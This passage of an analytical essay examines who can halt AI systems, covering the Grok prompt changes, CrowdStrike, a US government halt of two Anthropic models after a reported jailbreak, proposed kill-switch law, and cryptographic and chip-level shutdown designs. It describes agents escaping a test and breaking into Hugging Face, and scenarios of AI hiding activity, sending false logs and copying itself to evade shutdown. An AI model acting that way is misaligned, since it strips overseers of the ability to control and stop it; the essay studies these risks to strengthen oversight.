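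If the Kherson report is right, formal and effective authority clearly coincided. Musk controlled SpaceX, the service ran through the company's own systems, and the staff followed orders. The halt was quick, which supports the argument by defenders of sole authority that one person can act faster. But it also depended on one person's judgement about a war he was not fighting, and the soldiers who relied on the network had no warning and nobody to appeal to.

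A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could cut off a customer just as easily. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee seems designed to prevent this, because both exist to stop a company from doing too much. A customer who fears a sudden halt needs either a contract that forbids it or a second supplier.

### Too many who could change Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions for how Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised, broke its policies and had bypassed its normal review. It promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to have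 people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

This was the second such case in three months. In February, Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. If both accounts are true, one person acting alone could in practice change Grok, whatever xAI's policy said. The obvious remedy is to require a second person's approval. Such changes are rarely urgent, so the delay would do little harm.

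But both accounts come from xAI, which never named the person responsible for the May change. Musk had repeatedly made similar claims about South Africa in public. Outsiders couldn't rule out that somebody senior had wanted the change, or that an employee had made it to please the owner. Review by colleagues protects a system from a rogue employee but does little against an owner who can dismiss the reviewers.

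Review also fails when the reviewers don't understand what a change will do. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a software update that had put old instructions back into use for 16 hours, and did not describe that update as unauthorised.

### One party that could change everything

CrowdStrike, a computer security company, had the opposite weakness in July 2024. Its software has deep access to the Windows computers it protects and receives frequent updates so that it can recognise new attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, the company sent out an update that made the software look for 21 pieces of data when it had only 20. In looking for the missing one, the software read memory that it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. The automatic checker that should have caught the error was also faulty.

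CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the rest. Technicians had to restart many of those by hand and delete the file. Nearly all the affected machines were working again after about ten days.

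CrowdStrike had both the right and the ability to change all of its customers' machines, and it changed them all at once. A quorum would probably not have helped, because five people who relied on the same faulty checker would all have approved the update. A limit on how many machines a single change could affect would have helped. If the update had gone to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike later began releasing this kind of update in stages and gave customers more control over when to install it.

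xAI needed more people to approve each change, while CrowdStrike needed each change to reach fewer machines at first. An AI developer needs both safeguards, because a new version of a model can replace the old one for millions of users within hours. When a change repairs a dangerous flaw, releasing it in stages makes most users wait for the repair. A developer can avoid much of that delay by keeping the previous version ready, because going back to a version that people have already used for months is less risky than rushing out a new one.

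CrowdStrike meant only to change its software, but its update halted 8.5 million computers. Anyone who steals the power to change a widely used system can also halt it, even if another body holds the formal authority to order a halt.

### Outsiders who can look but not stop

In all these cases, people outside the company learned what had happened from leaks, company statements or the damage itself. In late 2026, two developers began to give outsiders access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within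 an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

This goes well beyond earlier practice. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models before release. Such tests give the company information about one model at one moment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers also shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. But METR could disclose a developer's non-public information only with that developer's approval. People inside the company every day are more likely to notice a problem nobody thought to ask about, or a dangerous internal system the company doesn't intend to release.

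As far as Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed, evaluators such as METR cannot halt a model, change it or block its release. They have access similar to a bank examiner's but less power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop. METR can only report to someone else. At Anthropic that might be the directors elected by the trust, and at OpenAI it might be the safety committee, which could then refuse a release.

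Reporting can still help a lot. The boards that didn't know about ChatGPT's launch or the Bing tests could not have objected in time, but an evaluator inside the company might have told them. Reporting helps less when a system is doing more damage every hour. An evaluator who saw agents escaping from a test would have to persuade an employee to stop them, and that employee might have orders to finish the test.

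Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor with the power to block, and evaluators could have a narrower version of that power. For example, any one of METR's six people could have the right to pause an internal test for a day while the directors considered the evidence. But a company that fears interruptions might show its evaluators less, and evaluators who need the company to keep inviting them might hesitate to use the power.

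Without such a right, an evaluator the company ignores can only publish its report and hope that someone with more power reads it. That could be a government. A government stop order in June 2026 took effect without a vote by the trust or the founders.

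## Can a government halt a frontier model, and should it hold that power alone?

A government can halt a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) if the model runs on the servers of a company that obeys. In June 2026, the United States got two of Anthropic's models taken offline worldwide within five hours of sending a letter. But the government relied on an export law, and later tests suggest the danger was small. An agent whose location or owner nobody knows would be much harder to stop.

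### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to catch risky requests.

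Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

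The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, says officials needed about an hour and a quarter to get Dario Amodei on the phone. If so, the government had trouble reaching the person it needed, as an engineer would if an order had to come from a missing boss.

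The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter and about a day after Jassy's warning, so the decision took much longer than the shutdown.

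The government's letter restricted who could use the two models but did not order a halt. The restriction became a halt only because Anthropic could not verify its users' citizenship. If it could have, it could have kept both models running for Americans, including American criminals. A developer with better identity checks could obey the same letter and keep its model running.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

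David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not honoured a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

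Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Two weeks of testing mostly supported the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and a Chinese one, found the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, a fact the first statement left out. Every other model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write such code too.

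Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. The government has said much less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at Commerce, told Congress in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear which evaluation Kessler meant.

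Still, officials had to decide on Friday without two weeks of tests. If the jailbreak had been broader than Amazon showed, the public would have had hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Even a small chance of that could justify a pause of a day or two, just as a 1% suspicion is enough for the travel company's manager to stop an agent. But it is a poor justification for an 18-day pause, because testers could have tried the same request on other models within hours.

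Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licences, but they don't have to approve this kind of letter. So Commerce acted as a sole authority. It issued the order quickly, as defenders of sole authority would have predicted, but the order was probably a mistake, as critics would have predicted.

### Getting the models back

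By the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again after Anthropic addressed the risks that worried the department, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

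Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

No rule told Anthropic what it had to do to get the models back, so the two sides negotiated the conditions while customers waited. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI contain almost no provisions for this kind of staged return based on evidence.

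The halt also hindered the repair, because until June 26 the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models the company was trying to fix. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers the government needed. An order meant to protect the public should therefore exempt the people making the repairs, perhaps under supervision.

The episode also gave the government more influence over releases. An executive order signed on June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. According to Perez, it expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. But in late June OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the scheme.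 A power to halt can become a veto over releases if developers expect the government to use it.

### A power borrowed from export law

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence for anything that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

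Using a model also probably doesn't count as exporting it. The user sends and receives text, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a precedent that weakens this argument. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

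Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework. His view is more credible because he supported Anthropic in its separate court case against the Pentagon, but he wrote before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A company under this kind of pressure will usually comply within hours and settle within weeks, long before a court can decide whether the order was lawful.

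### When the developer's switch is the threat

In June the government relied on Anthropic's ability to switch off its own models, though three months earlier the Pentagon had treated Anthropic's influence over its models as a danger.

Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for autonomous warfare without human control and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

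The Pentagon argued in court that it could not depend on a company that might cut off access at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it could not control its models after deployment.

The two designations were made under different laws, and courts have disagreed about them. A federal judge in California suspended one in March and ruled against it in August (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on September 25 (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). The majority accepted that a developer's continuing influence over its models can be a security risk. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range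 of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as such a risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

The ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's worry is reasonable for any customer whose work would suffer if a supplier cut it off, as reportedly happened to Ukrainian soldiers with Starlink. An army that needs a model in battle wants only its own chain of command to be able to stop it. But then nobody outside the army can stop it from misusing the model, which is the danger that most worries Davidson and colleagues. The court had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not who should be able to stop a model. Even so, its reasoning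 gives developers an incentive to surrender control to military customers, because they could lose the contract if they keep it.

### Who could order a halt today

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over the most capable models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model and require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

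This power applies to models on the European market, so it is poorly suited to some emergencies. A model that a company is testing on its own servers in California is not on that market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release. The procedure can begin with an evaluation and talks with the company, which suggests that its designers expected it to take weeks rather than hours.

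The Act requires AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as some medical devices, to have a stop button or something similar. Organisations using such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Perez objects that these provisions don't settle who may order a suspension, what evidence is enough, or when the system can restart.

South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency asks for one. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities call for the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. These powers are more direct than anything in American AI law, though the companies that make the leading American models are not based in either country.

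The United States has no AI law that lets anyone order a running system to stop. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. On September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". That wording suggests California is still working towards one. Perez surveyed forty laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping. None of them fully set out how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve and when to allow a restart.

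### What the Kill Switch Act would add

The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of the American gap. The text before the US House of Representatives covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system, if developing that system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The secretary of homeland security could act after any of these incidents:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
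- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified under the bill, because the model had only answered a request that its safeguards should have blocked. So the bill would have set a higher standard than Commerce applied in June. But it would leave export law unchanged, so Commerce could send the same kind of letter again.

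The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where testers try to make a system misbehave. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion covers that incident, but the government could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped. Congress could settle the dispute by clarifying the exclusion in one sentence.

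An order would have to be proportionate, and could cut off particular users instead of shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would make a restart possible. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. The fine would put much less pressure on a company like Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion.

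A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with no reply counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but that court ruled on the Pentagon's designation almost seven months after Hegseth made it. The bill sets no date on which an order lapses and doesn't say what would entitle a company to restart. A mistaken order could therefore last for months, which is the bill's worst flaw. An automatic expiry date would help, combined with the precautions described earlier against silencing the judge.

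By late August, the US House of Representatives had numbered the bill H.R. 9917 and sent it to committee. Rep. Ted Lieu was still pressing Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to his office.

### Why one halt may not be enough

An agent usually relies on several companies' systems, so it matters where someone stops it. In Perez's account, the model only produces text, such as a request to send an email. A separate program holds the passwords and carries out the request. Someone who cancels those passwords can therefore stop the program, whatever the model produces.

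In the travel company example, the hotel-booking system could cancel the agent's password. The double bookings would end, but the agent could still email customers to confirm rooms it had failed to book. If the developer cut off the model instead, both the double bookings and the emails would stop, but the payment system might keep charging cards for bookings already in the queue. If the agent had started a second copy of itself elsewhere, neither step would stop that copy.

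Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that the owner of the switch may not be the company that made the AI. Whoever orders a halt has to find the source of the trouble, choose the least disruptive way to end it, reach the person who controls that switch, and check that it worked.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the possible steps from mildest to most drastic.

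| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the agent or cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
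| Force network companies to cut it off | Many private companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent moves to computers abroad |

Several of these failures are kinds of decapitation described at the start, such as an operator who is unreachable or under someone else's control. Colgan and colleagues warn that the failures may not be independent. A capable system could at once deceive the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false records and hide its accounts. The probability calculations for groups of holders would then be far too optimistic.

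### Pulling the plug

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs, so the firm thinks nothing is wrong. The model's developer has no control over the agent.

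Officials would first have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Officials would then have to deal with the building's backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent incidents when they lost their connection to the grid.

The law is just as slow. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to halt a model would be a court order to the data centre's operator, with a power cut as a weak last resort. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe, so the finding applies mainly to moderately dangerous systems. The paper analyses American law and infrastructure but does not test a shutdown. It also excludes agents that can copy themselves elsewhere faster than officials can act. A shutdown is unlikely to work on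 those agents at all.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why a government needs to know who runs an AI system before it can order a halt. According to Perez, Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. On the first day, it would not have been obvious whom a government should order to stop them. Hugging Face could protect its own machines without anyone's permission, which ended the intrusion there but did not stop the agents.

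### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez also looked for stops in about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different companies classified each case independently, following rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, about 80% involved no stop, while in the other 240 or so, somebody or something stopped the system.

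When a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority. With vehicles, robots and agents, the means were mostly missing. More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because it includes the cases where a stop did happen, but it makes a simple story about uncontrollable machines less convincing.

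The 80% figure has several limits. A deepfake may have done its damage before anyone notices it, leaving nothing to halt. The database may also omit cases in which someone stopped a system early and prevented the harm, which would make stops look rarer than they are. Whether a stop was possible is a matter of judgement, and two language models can make the same mistakes. Most of these cases have little to do with frontier models, so the study is better evidence that authority is often unclear than of how often a halt would fail in an emergency.

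A law naming who may order a stop could therefore help a good deal with the more ordinary harms, but it would achieve little with agents and robots unless someone also built the means to stop them.

### Should the government be the only one?

There is a good case for letting a government halt a frontier model, but not for giving it that power alone. In July the victim acted before the government or the developer knew whose agents were responsible. A developer should also be free to stop its own model, since it may see the danger first.

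The two disputes with Anthropic add another reason, because the government was at once the company's regulator, its customer and its opponent in court. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The letter contained no standard that would have made it easy to rule out spite as a motive, though Hegseth's reaction does not prove that officials acted out of spite.

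The government's claim to a special role is strongest when rival companies need to stop together. On September 12, Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints as AI becomes more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

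The subscribers may lose, since supporting a slowdown in public is not the same as secretly agreeing to one. But the suit itself makes it harder for companies to coordinate a halt. Suppose an executive discovers that several companies' agents share a dangerous flaw. A call to the other companies proposing a joint halt could become evidence in an antitrust case, so the executive may consult a lawyer before calling them.

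A government order would avoid this, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. But no order could be issued if an attack had made the only official with that power unreachable. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A waiver that also covered short emergency halts, but not prices or releases, would let the companies act together while the official was unreachable.

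## Can control be shared without becoming slow or easy to steal?

Sharing control need not slow it down, but protecting the shared keys from theft usually does. Cryptography lets several people share a key so that none can use it alone, and computers can combine their approvals in under a second. Most of the delay comes from reaching the people, checking who they are, and opening any vault that holds the keys. That delay does little harm before a release but could be disastrous when someone needs to halt a system.

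### Splitting a key

A digital key is a very large number. If the travel company gives each of its three managers a copy of the key that restarts its agent, a thief needs only one copy. If it cuts the number into three pieces, losing one piece makes the key useless, and each piece reveals part of the number. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method called secret sharing that avoids these problems.

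The simplest version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the restart key is 7, and any two of the three managers should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. The key is the line's height at x = 0, and each manager receives the height at a different nonzero x. After each calculation, the computer divides by 11 and keeps only the remainder, so every result is between 0 and 10.

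| Manager (x) | 7 + 3x | Number received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Managers 1 and 2 can recover the key by combining their numbers. Counting forward from 10 to 2 on the 11-hour clock takes three steps, so the slope is 3. Going back 3 from manager 1's number, 10, gives the key, 7.

Manager 1 alone learns nothing about the key. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each possible key fits exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick any slope.

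To require k people out of n, the computer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the key, and the computer picks the other coefficients at random. Holder i receives f(i), and the key is f(0). The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number larger than both s and n, usually one with dozens of digits. Any k points determine the polynomial. With only k − 1 points, every possible key fits exactly one polynomial through those points, so a thief who has stolen that many learns nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

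Secret sharing still has two practical weaknesses. A thief can collect shares over several years, so the holders should occasionally replace them with new shares of the same key and destroy the old ones. The holders also must reassemble the key to use it, and anyone who controls the computer where they do this can copy the key and use it without them from then on.

Forethought's proposed international project would have the same difficulty. Six of its nine founding countries would have to agree before the model's weights could be decrypted. This would protect the weights in storage, but the project's computers need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a thief who broke into those computers might not need any country's agreement.

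### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures let the holders of a shared key sign a message without putting the key back together. A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. In a threshold scheme, each holder uses a share of the private key to make part of the signature, and a computer combines the parts.

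Suppose the managers' key is still 7, the order to restart the agent has the number 6, and signing means multiplying the two and taking the remainder after division by 11. The product is 42, so the signature is 9. Manager 1 multiplies their share, 10, by 6 and gets a remainder of 5. Manager 2 multiplies their share, 2, by 6 and gets a remainder of 1. The rule for combining these two managers' results is to double the first and subtract the second. This gives 9, the correct signature, without anyone having to reveal a share or calculate the key.

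In this toy version, anyone could divide the signature by 6 to find the key. Real schemes use a kind of arithmetic in which multiplying is easy but reversing the multiplication would take impossibly long. The managers could sign from different cities within minutes, and a thief who broke into one manager's computer would get only one share.

The company could also use different keys for different powers. Each manager could have a personal key that halts the agent, and restarting it could require two shares of a common key. Someone who stole a personal key could halt the agent but not restart it.

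A threshold signature doesn't stop people from approving the wrong thing. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although moving the money required several people's approval. The hackers had altered the web page that the approvers used, so the approvers gave genuine signatures to a theft that looked like a routine transfer. Officials who approve the release of an AI model should therefore check what they are signing on separate devices, preferably made by different companies.

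A signature also has no effect on a computer that doesn't check for one. Whoever runs the servers may be able to remove the check, leaving the quorum with authority over the model but no way to stop it.

### The keys to the internet's address book

The internet has relied on a shared key since 2010. When someone types a web address, the domain name system looks up the numerical address of the right computer. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has forged the answer. The shared key is the single root key used to verify all the keys below it. A thief with that key could forge answers that pass those checks and help send people to fake websites.

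The root key is kept at two secure sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven officers, and IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, requires three of the seven to take part before anyone can use the key (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The officers cannot work for the organisations that run the root. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 14 by name and country, from places as far apart as Chile, Zimbabwe and Sri Lanka. It also names 12 backups and seven people who hold recovery shares.

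Officers travel to the site for a ceremony that anyone can watch online. They take smartcards from safe deposit boxes and use them to unlock a device containing the key. The device is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The smartcards all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and having several people in the room.

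The device used in the ceremony contains the whole key, so the ceremony does not use a threshold signature. IANA uses secret sharing for the backups, which are encrypted copies of the root key. Five of the seven recovery holders must combine their shares to decrypt them. A thief who stole five shares would still need the encrypted copies, which stay inside the secure sites. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

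A site can lose four of its seven officers and still sign, but losing three recovery holders makes the backups useless. If an attack has an illustrative 20% chance of removing each person, it would leave too few officers about 0.5% of the time and too few recovery holders about 15% of the time. The stricter rule for recovery is reasonable because IANA should rarely need the backups.

IANA also has plans for when too few officers are available. If the officers can't travel and the current signatures are about to expire, the officers can send their physical keys by courier. If that fails, staff can drill open the boxes while filming themselves, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). If both sites are out of reach, staff can create a temporary root key somewhere else and publish it.

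So the staff can get around the quorum in an emergency. The officers protect the root key from secret misuse, but they could not physically stop an operator willing to break the rules openly. Other people would have some protection, because a temporary key would work only if network operators trusted it, and they could refuse one that looked suspicious. A company that shares its release key among outsiders should likewise find out whether its own engineers could bypass those outsiders.

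This system is secure partly because it is slow. IANA only has to be able to hold a ceremony on 30 days' notice, and it can wait that long because it signs in advance. The ceremony on November 13, 2025 was to sign for the first quarter of 2026, which began seven weeks later (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*). Each ceremony produces enough signatures for more than three months, a former officer wrote in LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*. If IANA expects a long disruption, it can sign further ahead, an option it added in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

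A developer could plan a new model's release on a similar timetable. But nobody can sign a halt order seven weeks before an emergency, so the people who can halt a system need keys they can use immediately, even though such keys are easier to steal.

### Chips that stop without permission

Each root signature expires after at most 21 days. If IANA stopped producing new ones, software that checks signatures would start rejecting the answers it received. Some researchers similarly want AI chips to stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission.

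*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design, which would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever has authority over the chip. That authority signs the number to create a licence and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds a certain number of operations to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops an essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data. The block uses a new random number each time, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

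Petrie chose expiring permission because a stop order cannot reliably reach a stolen chip that is shielded and offline. Thousands of blocks make tampering difficult because a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a global form of shared control. He would use it only if legal liability for harm caused by AI proved too weak. To keep running, large AI chips, but not consumer ones, would need weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If the bodies stopped signing, the world's available computing power would fall by 90% to 99%, ideally for a year or two at a critical moment.

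The two designs differ in whom they can stop. Petrie's licences are specific to each block, so the authority could cut off a single data centre, but it could also play favourites. Buterin's signatures would work on every chip or on none, which makes it hard for a government to exempt its own army but equally hard to exempt a hospital. The signers might also hesitate to use a power that stops everything at once.

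### Who gains when the signers disappear

If an AI system's permission to run expires unless its signers renew it, killing the signers eventually halts the system. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to do the opposite and launch missiles when the leaders stopped communicating.

Making an AI system stop when its controllers fall silent protects well against a runaway or stolen system, because a thief cannot keep it running by attacking its owners. But it rewards sabotage, because silencing the controllers shuts the system down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to want to stop rivals' AI projects, and such a state could attack a few officials who hold signing keys instead of a fortified data centre. A blackmailer could also threaten those officials.

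Buterin's rule that all three bodies must sign makes this worse, because any one of them can halt every chip by refusing. With a 20% chance of losing each signer, an attack would interrupt the renewals 49% of the time, compared with 10% if any two signatures were enough. The advantage is that an attacker would have to corrupt all three bodies to keep a dangerous system running.

Longer licences give the owners more time to recover from an attack, but they delay a halt by the same amount. Suppose the signers issue a seven-day licence every day. If they stop, the chips keep working for at least six days. That may be long enough to replace signers silenced by an attack, but it also lets a system the signers have discovered to be dangerous run for that long after they refuse to renew.

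Expiring licences are a poor substitute for a halt that someone can order immediately, but they are more useful as a backup for chips that nobody can reach. A licence can also run out at an inconvenient moment. Perez points out that the EU AI Act requires the stop control on a high-risk system to bring it to a halt "in a safe state", and a chip that suddenly stops doing addition might not leave the system in one. Operators would need a warning well before the licence expired.

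In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. After a strike like the one on Amazon's data centres, the owner would need new licences even if the chips survived and power returned. The same attack might have cut the connection to the signers. Petrie suggests sending the licences by satellite or carrying them to the site on a storage device.

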